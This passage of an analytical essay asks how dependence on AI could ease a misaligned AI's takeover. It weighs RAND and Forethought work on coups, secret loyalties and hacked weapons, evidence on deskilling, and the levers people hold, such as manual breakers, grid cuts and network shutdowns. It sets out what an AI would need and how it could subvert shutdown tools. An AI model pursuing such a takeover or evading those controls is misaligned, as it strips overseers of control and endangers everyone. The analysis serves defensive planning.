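They concluded that an attempt lacking any of the four would fail. Extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and would not happen by accident, but Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because of this risk, since people care a great deal about its benefits.

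The study's list can be used to compare societies, though the study does not do this itself. Dependence could provide much of the second and fourth items, because a government might connect AI to its weapons, and companies might automate the power stations and factories that keep AI running. At present, according to the study, the infrastructure AI relies on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Dependence does not give an AI a hostile objective, and it would not by itself make an AI better at deception.

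### Taking over without killing everyone

An AI could take over without causing human extinction, and a conqueror can usually stop once the other side gives up. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nearly nine million people, surrendered after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed roughly a thousand. Many outcomes that RAND counted as failures to cause extinction would be enough for a takeover. If a nuclear war left only scattered survivors who could no longer organise resistance, an AI that could keep running would have no opponent. Once in permanent control, it could also take as long as it liked to decide what to do with people.

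The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it would be for an AI. A German army had already overrun much of the country, and the occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. An AI would have to overcome those other countries too, and then stay in control. This is still easier than finding and killing everyone, but it requires ruling people who want their power back, a problem RAND did not need to study.

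Takeover also requires less self-sufficiency. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power stations, mine raw materials, make chips and build more robots. An AI would have to reach this point before it killed everyone, or it would destroy itself too. But she thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work.

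In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, disagree about how long AI will need people and how many it would need. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives a median of 50 years, because robots still lack human dexterity and are expensive to maintain. He thinks that a decade or more before then, an AI could make all of a society's major decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces carried out its instructions. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because someone would have to be at each mine or telephone pole where a robot could not finish the job. He hopes that people would refuse to live like that.

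If Lee is right, an AI that took over before robots could replace those workers would face tens of millions of people who could strike or sabotage its equipment. A stronger AI might persuade them to keep working or watch them closely enough to prevent strikes and sabotage, but a weaker one would need them to have no good alternative to working.

### The two societies compared

The table compares what the same misaligned AI would have to do in each society. In the dependent society, AI runs most offices, factories and weapons, and few people could do the work instead.

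| Requirement | Self-reliant society | Dependent society |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power safe from shutdown | The AI must steal or rent servers and hide what it uses them for. | It already runs on servers that hospitals, banks and ministries need. Their owners can still switch them off, but at a high cost. |
| Money | It must earn or steal money and find ways to spend it unnoticed. | It already manages budgets and makes payments. It must divert them without setting off checks. |
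| Human helpers | It must pay, persuade or threaten people, any of whom might report it. | It needs fewer helpers because machines do most of the work, and many of the remaining staff already follow its instructions. |
| Physical force | It must win over armed people, or build or capture weapons. | It already operates drones, robots and vehicles. It must get past any limits on how it uses them. |
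| Keeping itself running | It needs the cooperation of workers in power stations, mines and chip factories. | It already does most of this work, though people may still do some repairs. |
| Coordination between AIs | It must find other AIs that will join it, and agree a plan with them. | Unchanged. More AIs hold useful positions, but they still have to cooperate. |
| Concealment | It must hide its aims until people can no longer stop it. | Unchanged. It still has to hide them, although fewer people may be able to spot the signs. |

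Prior dependence may make the largest difference at the physical force step, as Greenblatt's sudden robot coup illustrates. RAND warns that if robots were in wide use, millions could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Warehouse robots would make poor soldiers, but an army's own robots would already be armed.

Automation could also give AI the practical knowledge it needs to keep itself running. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what those workers know, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing, is not written down. An AI that seized a chip factory today would have the same difficulty. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge because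 automating the jobs would be profitable. An AI might therefore have learned the work long before it attempted a takeover, and the people who once did it might have retired.

No society is yet close to the conditions in the dependent column. In a second Planned Obsolescence post from 2026, Cotra writes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. In the most automated stage she forecasts, every country relies on a fully automated military, and AI systems could take over trivially if they wanted to. By then, they would also outperform people at practically any physical task whose result can be measured. Because dependence and capability rise together in her scenario, it cannot show whether dependence would let a less capable AI take over.

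In the table, "already operates" also covers very different degrees of control. An AI that pays a hospital's suppliers may have a spending limit and no access to anything else. A weak AI might fail to get around that limit, just as it would fail to rob a bank.

One AI also might not control everything in the dependent column. If the bank, the army and the power company use different models, and no shared supplier gives one AI a way into the others' systems, each AI has only part of what a takeover needs. The AI that controls the drones would still have to persuade the one that controls the electricity to help.

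## What humans lose when their labour and skills are no longer needed

In a society that people still run, a misaligned AI needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and they can refuse. Human rulers have always had the same problem. Strikes, desertion and quiet non-compliance have brought down governments that had far more weapons than their opponents, because the people who were supposed to fire the weapons or keep the economy going stopped doing so.

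### The power to refuse

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent struggle on this dependence. He starts from the premise that a ruler has no more power in body and mind than anyone else, so the power to rule must come from other people (excerpts, International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, 2016). In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), Sharp lists six sources of that power. The last column of the table applies his list to automation, which he did not discuss.

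| Source of power | How people supply it | What automation could change |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | They accept the ruler's right to rule. | Little. An AI has no such right unless people grant it one. |
| Human resources | They obey and help. | Machines replace many of the helpers. |
| Skills and knowledge | They know how to do what the ruler needs. | AI learns the work, and people may forget it. |
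| Intangible factors | They have habits of obedience or share a faith. | People may get used to following AI advice. |
| Material resources | They produce goods and run transport and communications. | Automated firms do this without them. |
| Sanctions | Police and soldiers punish those who disobey. | Robots and surveillance systems do some of the punishing. |

Resistance begins when people stop accepting a ruler's authority and then withhold their help. The ruler turns to punishment, but this also requires helpers, and police who sympathise with the crowd may do the job badly or not at all. If enough people hold out despite the punishment, nobody carries out the ruler's orders. Sharp thinks resistance is more effective the more people disobey, the more institutions join them, and the more the ruler depends on them. Automation reduces that dependence. If a port can unload ships without dockers,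 a strike by every docker in the country will not close it.

A ruler can deal with isolated people one by one, but institutions such as unions, churches, professional bodies and town councils let people act together. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may lose their union as well as their wages.

Martin (1989) objects in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* that Sharp reduces politics to rulers and subjects and neglects structures such as capitalism and bureaucracy. Factory workers are free to walk out, for example, but the owner can usually hire others. Martin also points out that people's ability to withdraw support depends partly on technology. A community that can feed and shelter itself can resist for longer than one that needs outside help. Dependence on AI therefore looks worse than Sharp's theory alone would suggest. Even workers an AI still needed might be unable to hold out against it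 if it also ran their food supply.

### How often refusal has worked

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all sought to remove a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it had a discernible effect and its goal was achieved within two years of its end. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

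The finding most relevant to takeover is that campaigns facing a violent crackdown were more than four times as likely to succeed when soldiers and police defected on a large scale. But the security forces defected in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, for instance, civilians or officials may have changed sides instead. Robot soldiers would remove one important way of winning, but the others would remain until machines could replace officials and workers too. It is also unclear how much defections contribute to victory, since soldiers may desert a government because it already looks likely to fall.

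Refusal has worked less well recently. Chenoweth (2020, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*) extended the count to 2019 and found similar averages for the whole period, with 51% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeding. But the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% after 2010, and the rate for violent campaigns fell to 8%. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which looks only at mass movements demanding democracy, estimates that about 90% of them have been defeated since 2010.

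Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements explain most of this. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Campaigns now organise online, where governments can watch them, and more of them have violent fringes. They also rely on demonstrations and neglect strikes, which disrupt a government more. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China against COVID-19, and it closed all but three checkpoints. The strike worked because the city could not do without hospital staff during an epidemic. Movements were already using this kind of leverage less before AI threatened to remove it.

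Other researchers dispute the original finding. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, found it highly sensitive to the choice of variables and to overlooked campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth had themselves warned that movements crushed early might be missing from the data. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, report that some results were wrong in ways that favoured civil resistance, and conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an August 2026 working paper with Stephan that defends the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

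This dispute is about whether nonviolence works better than violence. The argument about dependence requires only the weaker claim that rulers can fall when enough of the people they rely on stop helping. Cases such as Serbia in 2000, where security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators, are enough to show this. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate for defections comes from the same contested data, which include only rulers who needed people.

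### Coups without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers what would happen if rulers no longer needed human labour. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and all of them needed people to carry them out. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Someone who commanded autonomous weapons would not need to win soldiers over. After the coup, the new ruler could replace striking workers with AI, and eventually even the supporters who had helped.

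Forethought describes four ways to use military AI in a coup. A head of state might get the armed forces to adopt weapons that obey the leader even when the orders are illegal. An AI developer might give the weapons a secret loyalty, so that they pass every test and later obey the developer. An attacker might hack the weapons. Or a company with far better AI than anyone else might secretly build its own army. The first three require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons, but not to have automated everything. Some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, when those battalions could keep other troops from intervening.

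In one of the report's scenarios, plotters attempt a coup without robots. They hack an AI adviser that most of the army's officers have come to rely on, and it tells all of those officers at once that the coup has broad support and has almost succeeded. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, so the officers' belief could make the message true.

The plotters in these scenarios are human. Forethought adds that if they unknowingly used a misaligned AI, it might take power from them after their coup succeeded. A misaligned AI might also attempt a takeover without human plotters, and only part of the argument applies to that case.

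Losing people who can refuse orders would help an AI as much as a human plotter. A robot that obeys every order from headquarters will also obey a forged one, whether a general or an AI forged it. Either could also hack the weapons, particularly if many share the same software and therefore the same flaws. An AI would have one advantage over any human plotter, because its helpers could be copies of itself, whereas Sharp's ruler has only one body and one mind and needs other people's help.

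Secret loyalty closely resembles misalignment, since in both cases a system appears to serve its owner while pursuing something else. Someone has to insert a secret loyalty and might be caught doing so, whereas misalignment can arise unintentionally. However, a developer who inserts a secret loyalty makes every system loyal to the same person or group, while systems that became misaligned by accident might have different goals.

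An AI also has no legal claim to obedience. A president can argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, but an AI would have to forge orders or work through a human figurehead. In an ordinary coup, much of the army stands aside because the officers can imagine serving under the new ruler. They might be much less willing to stand aside for an AI, so a few automated battalions might not be enough to seize power unless the AI could hide its role.

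Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, so its report doesn't show that a weaker AI could do the same. Building an army in secret, or hacking most of an existing one at once, would take exceptional ability, but ordering robots to surround a parliament would take very little if the robots already obeyed the AI, as in Greenblatt's sudden robot coup.

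### Military automation in 2026

Armed forces have automated target selection much faster than they have replaced soldiers. The US military uses Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help choose what to strike. Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026). One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

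Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. If so, people could still refuse to approve a strike. But at such a pace, each person may have little time to decide, even with many working in parallel. Someone who approves targets from a list also has less information about them than someone who helped find them.

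The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, 2026). The plan shows that the US expects to rely more on such weapons, but it doesn't show how many soldiers they will replace. For now, a coup in Washington would need many people in uniform to take part or choose not to stop it.

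### Losing the skill to do without AI

People whose labour nobody needs may still have useful skills. A redundant grid engineer, for example, might be able to help run a power station by hand. Such people are part of a society's fallback capacity.

Dependence on AI would weaken resistance to a takeover for long only if people could no longer do the work without AI or could no longer train replacements. Suppose a hospital has to disconnect its AI. If its doctors work more slowly without it, patients wait longer, but the delays shrink as the doctors get back into practice. Slower work could still help an attacker during a crisis lasting a few days. If the doctors cannot do the work at all, treatment stops until the hospital finds or trains people who can, which may take years. If nobody is left who can teach the work, people have to rediscover it.

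The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After that, the doctors used AI for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

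A drop of about a fifth in three months is large for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed as well, and it did not test whether the doctors recovered their skill after a period without AI. They had become worse at working unaided, but they still found most of what they had found before.

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann,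 2016), a simulator study of 126 airline pilots, found that recent practice affected manual flying more than total experience did.

These results are fairly reassuring about hand skills, which seem to survive years of light use and improve with practice. They are less reassuring about judgement, which people would first need to work out what was wrong if an AI had failed or was deceiving them. The pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. People who learn a job with AI from the start may have no earlier skill to recover.

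Studies of programmers come closer to that situation. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they did not know, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The assisted group did not finish significantly faster. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, they averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. Within the assisted group, those who asked the AI to explain things scored higher than those who let it write everything. The experiment covered one short session with one library, so it cannot show whether the assisted programmers would have caught up.

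Experienced programmers seem reluctant to give AI up. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 of them took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, so losing the tools would not have slowed them down. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that when METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The missing tasks made the results unreliable. People who avoid working without AI will get less practice at it, although the programmers' reluctance does not mean that they were unable to do the work.

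None of these studies found experts who could no longer do their jobs. An inability to train replacements would be even harder to detect, because it appears only when experienced people leave. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports a possible early sign from US payroll records. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of this. If the decline continues, there will be fewer experienced developers in twenty years, and so fewer people who can teach the work.

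### How far people are from economic irrelevance

Most people are still a long way from being economically unnecessary. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). US employers typically lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people in a single month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above the previous trend.

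The layoff count is an imperfect measure of automation. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out jobs they never advertised because AI could do the work. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be a little over 1% of US jobs. A general strike would still bring the economy to a halt, so workers keep the leverage Sharp described. They would lose it only if machines could do most of their work. AI systems might then gain that leverage, if they could refuse to work.

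However, employment figures for the whole economy may not show whether humans have been replaced in the jobs where their refusal could most hinder a takeover. The US has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, less than 1% of the number in work. If robots replaced most of them and they found other jobs, unemployment could stay at 4% even though the country had lost the soldiers who might have refused to take part in a coup.

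## Which physical means of stopping AI survive automation

People can obstruct a takeover by refusing to cooperate. Because every AI runs on machines, they can also switch those machines off, cut their power, disconnect them, stop repairing them or destroy them. People don't have to be cleverer than the AI to do this, but they must be able to reach the right equipment, know how to work it without the AI's help, and accept the consequences.

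Dependence on AI can take away physical means of stopping it in two ways. Some no longer exist, for instance because a power company has removed its manual controls or laid off the crews who used them. Others still work, but using them would do too much harm, because hospitals and food deliveries would stop along with the AI. A government that is desperate enough can accept that harm in an emergency, but it may need years to rebuild a means that no longer exists.

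| Lever | Who has to act | What they need | How fast it works | What automation could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off machines | Data centre staff | Access to the building and knowledge of which machines run the AI | Seconds to minutes | Few staff remain on site, and software restarts the AI elsewhere. |
| Cutting power | Grid operators and field crews | Breakers they can work by hand | Minutes to days, depending on backup supplies | Data centres generate their own power, and fewer crews remain. |
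| Isolating networks | Network operators | Knowledge of all the connections | Minutes for a building, much longer for a country | More services fail when the connection goes. |
| Halting chips and repairs | Governments, manufacturers and technicians | Records of where chips are, and agreement among suppliers | Months to years | Robots make the chips and do the repairs. |
| Using force | Police and armed forces | The AI's location, and weapons it does not control | Hours to days | Robots guard the sites or replace the soldiers. |

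An off switch is often a good safeguard if people notice the danger in time and can reach the right equipment. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that it does not undo what has already happened. Switching off an AI will not reverse payments it has sent or cancel instructions that other systems are carrying out.

### Switching off machines and cutting their power

The quickest physical way to stop an AI is for the data centre's own staff to cut the power. Large sites usually have emergency power-off controls and hand-operated breakers, mainly to protect staff from fire and electric shock. These shut down everything in a room or building, including any hospital records or bank systems running there. To stop only the AI, staff have to know which machines it is using, and they would normally look that up in the software that assigns work to machines and restarts failed jobs. An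 AI that controlled this software could show them the wrong machines or restart itself on others.

An electricity company can cut power to a data centre without the data centre's cooperation. Kazakhstan's grid operator did this to cryptocurrency miners in early 2022, when electricity was short. In Canada, Hydro-Québec can make its blockchain customers reduce their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A government could put similar terms into the contracts of AI data centres before connecting them. But cutting off cryptocurrency miners does little harm, because hospitals don't depend on them as they might on AI data centres.

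A data centre can keep running after it loses grid power. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes until diesel generators start, and the fuel on site often lasts a day or two. After that, people would have to block fuel deliveries to stop it. A site with its own gas turbines needs no grid connection, but whoever controls the gas pipeline could cut off its fuel. A site with its own nuclear reactor might run for more than a year before it needed new fuel, so to stop it sooner, people would have to go in and shut the reactor down.

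Grid operators mostly open and close breakers through control software, and an AI running that software could ignore an order to cut supply. It could also cut supply to everyone else. Safety equipment is vulnerable too if it runs on software. In 2017, hackers used malware called Triton against the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which was designed to shut the plant down in dangerous conditions. A manual handle on a breaker has no software to attack, but someone has to be there to turn it.

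### Ukraine's grid in December 2015

The most useful test of manual control so far comes from Ukraine, where hackers caused the first publicly acknowledged power cuts by cyberattack. On 23 December 2015, they attacked three regional electricity distributors within 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power. These figures come from *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US agency CISA based on interviews with the companies' staff. Early reports counted only 80,000 customers because they covered one company, Kyivoblenergo, where the hackers disconnected 30 substations. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

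*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reconstructs the attack. The hackers may have spent six months or more inside the companies' networks. They stole staff credentials and opened the breakers with the companies' own control software. They also tried to slow the recovery by wiping computers, disabling devices that linked control rooms to substations, and flooding a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

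The companies restored power without the software. Field staff went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS's early account, *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. Repairing the automated system took much longer. When the US alert came out two months later, all three companies were still running under constraints.

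Attackers could cut power on these grids remotely, but staff could still restore it by hand. SANS and E-ISAC think the companies were attractive targets partly because so many of their breakers could be opened remotely. Several people involved doubted that a more automated grid would have recovered as well. SANS warned that utilities relying more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. SecurityWeek's *Role of Malware in Ukrainian Power Outages Analyzed* reports that Robert M. Lee, one of the investigators, expected a similar attack to do less damage in the United States or Europe, but thought operators there might find it harder to restore power.

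US Senator Risch's office (2019) said the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology. Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* describes a bill that passed both houses of Congress and ordered research into isolating the most critical grid equipment from digital controls.

All of this is expert judgement, because no highly automated grid had suffered the same attack for comparison. The outage was also small, and SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on Ukraine's power system as low. The hackers struck once, but an AI attempting a takeover might keep attacking for weeks and also target the repair crews' phones and vehicles.

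The manual switching used in the recovery would probably also work against an AI attacker, though. Once a crew has switched a breaker to manual, the breaker generally ignores remote commands, however clever the sender is. Most defences get weaker as the attacker gets more capable, but this one hardly does. A society that gives it up therefore loses a defence that could have worked against quite an advanced AI.

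The number of crews matters as well as their skill. Suppose a hypothetical company has ten crews, and each crew takes an hour to reach and restore a substation. Together they can restore 30 substations in three hours. If the company has cut back to two crews because software does the routine switching, the same job takes fifteen hours. By then, the backup batteries in many mobile phone masts may be flat, and the crews may have trouble talking to each other.

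New grid equipment could increase the number of sites crews must cover. In December 2025 attackers hit substations that connect Polish wind and solar farms to the grid. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* notes that operators typically run such substations remotely, with no staff on site. Manual recovery may still be possible, since Ukrainian crews also had to travel to their substations. But a grid with many small, scattered sites needs more people who can drive out to them and have enough practice to know what to do there.

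### Disconnecting networks

Disconnecting a building takes minutes if somebody knows where all its cables and wireless links are. The AI inside keeps running but can no longer copy itself elsewhere or direct anything outside. If copies have already spread to many countries, people would have to disconnect far more than one building.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do by itself, at short notice and with global effect, against an AI outside human control that threatened an imminent catastrophe. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world or was about to. He did not study local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, although he expects them to be an important part of any response.

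One of the three options he examined is shutting down the internet, which could be done in several ways:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could all stop telling other networks how to reach them, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. But Washington would need control of most of these companies at the same moment, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and probably start to reverse it.
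- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the US. If all twelve shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day. An AI could go on using the numerical addresses, since names are there for the convenience of people.
- **Cables.** People could unplug the exchanges where networks meet and the cables that cross the oceans. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful amount of time.

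After any of these measures, people would still have to find and delete the AI, and organise this without the internet while payments, traffic control and industrial equipment were failing. Reliance on AI makes the disruption worse, even when the systems people rely on have nothing to do with the emergency. When the connection goes, a clinic loses a diagnostic system that it relies on in a distant data centre, and a warehouse's robots stop working if their instructions come from one.

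Vermeer's doubts about an internet shutdown mostly concern a very capable AI, one that could set up its own routes through systems it controlled or manage without domain names. A weaker AI might be unable to do either, so a shutdown might work against it. Its main protection would then be people's reluctance to accept the disruption a shutdown would cause.

### Force, and AI against AI

Soldiers or police can destroy a data centre in their own country within hours if they know where it is. They rarely need to, because cutting its power is easier and does less damage. Force may be needed if the site has its own power supply, if someone is defending it, or if it is in a country that refuses to act, in which case an attack could start a war. Vermeer briefly considered strikes on power stations and computing sites but left them out because they seemed hard to carry out on a global scale.

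He did examine the most extreme form of force, detonating nuclear warheads high above the Earth. The blast sends out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150.

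Nobody can say how well a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would work against an AI without trying it. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse about tenfold, and large computing sites may be better protected than most of what people need to survive. The power grid would probably be badly damaged. Other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for the start of an attack on them and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success could be met, particularly on a global scale. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, the pulse could leave it better off than the people who used the weapon.

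That last risk grows with automation. At present, a pulse that destroyed the grid would eventually stop an AI too, because people would no longer be repairing its machines. Robots that could do the repairs would make the pulse much less useful against an AI, and people who had forgotten how to live without electronics would suffer more from it.

Ordinary force is available only if the soldiers, or the robots that have replaced them, still take orders from people.

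Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with specialised AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread to the computers the rogue AI was using and take up their processing power. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Hunter/killer AI would have a considerable advantage because its makers could give it entire data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing power one device at a time. But to keep up with a rogue AI, it might need so much independence that people could lose control of it as well.

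He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. Unlike a breaker or a cable cutter, which people can use without trusting any AI, hunter/killer AI would be another defence that works only if an AI stays loyal. A society that had lost its other means of stopping AI would have little choice but to rely on it.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He recommends more research, planning with other countries before a crisis, and above all preventing one. His conclusion does not necessarily apply to every AI that gets out of control, because the AI he describes might be deeply integrated with important systems and able to survive without human maintainers. Society has already lost a good deal in that scenario.

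### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

Physical means of stopping AI do little good if officials don't know which ones to use. RAND tested this with a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which it ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior US officials advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

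The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the government finds out that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

Participants first wanted to know who had attacked, because their response depended on it. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if it was an AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not easily do both. An AI that wanted to delay a shutdown might therefore not need to hide its attack, as long as people blamed one another for it.

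In all four sessions, participants questioned whether the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown of networked machines. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, but there was none, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. They also did not know how a shutdown would affect the economy and daily life. Many of the robots might have come from abroad, so officials would have to work with foreign manufacturers as well as domestic ones.

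Some participants suggested building physical off switches into such machines, since a compromised robot might ignore a command sent over a network. Others worried about security and civil rights, because a switch that lets the government stop any car or robot could be abused. Participants also identified steps that would make sense whoever was attacking, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres. By the second half, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far.

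RAND wrote the scenario and decided how far the AI had spread, so the exercises cannot show that stopping it would be impossible. The participants' missing lists and untested plans are more informative. The story takes place in late 2025 or early 2026, in a world otherwise much like the real one, where people still run nearly everything, so heavy dependence on AI did not cause these problems. Dependence would make both worse, because there would be more machines to find and more services relying on each of them.

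### How long AI will need people to maintain it

Cutting off new chips is the slowest way to stop an AI. Governments can restrict exports, watch shipments and keep inventories of the most powerful chips, and some chips could report their own location. These measures limit how fast an AI can grow and help people find it, but they don't take away the chips it already has. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, it would still have more than half of them after six years.

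An AI would probably struggle to keep running well before then, because its chips need electricity and cooling, which depend on people to mend pumps, replace transformers and deliver fuel. If all these people stopped working, a data centre might fail within days or weeks. Withholding maintenance is therefore a much stronger way to stop an AI than cutting off its chip supply, but it only works if many people, including power company workers, refuse to cooperate at the same time.

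Software already handles some of what used to be maintenance work. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta reported that its staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software dealt with the other interruptions. The software could restart the job on working machines, but it could not physically replace a broken chip.

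To maintain its infrastructure without people, AI would need robots with good enough hands, and estimates of when those will exist vary widely. Cotra expects AI that can sustain itself without people within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for both views. Millions of robots are already in use, far more than the number of people in the US government and armed forces, and developers are starting to train robots with the methods that improved chatbots. But these robots are drones, autonomous vehicles and other mobile machines, few of which could replace a transformer. Humanoid robots might be able to, but the market for them was still at an early stage in 2025.

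The order in which robots take over jobs may matter more than the date when they can do all of them. As long as one job essential to running the AI still needs people, those people could in principle stop the AI by refusing to work. But the fewer of them there are, the easier they are to bribe, threaten or watch.

The same robots that free an AI from relying on human technicians would also leave society short of the technicians it needs to recover from an attack. Vermeer and colleagues warn that after a large attack using hijacked robots, people trained to repair the damage might be scarce if robots had been doing the repairs. In Ukraine, the crews who restored the power had kept their jobs because the grid still needed them. A power company with robot crews would have no such people to send, and it might not trust its robots.

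Building robots for particular tasks could slow this down. Vermeer and colleagues favour this approach, along with compulsory security standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A robot that can only move boxes could not help an AI that needs a new cooling pump. They admit that few such restrictions come without an economic cost, because a robot that can do many jobs is worth more to its owner.

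### When a working lever costs too much

Many of these levers will probably still work long after a lack of fallback capacity has made people reluctant to use them.

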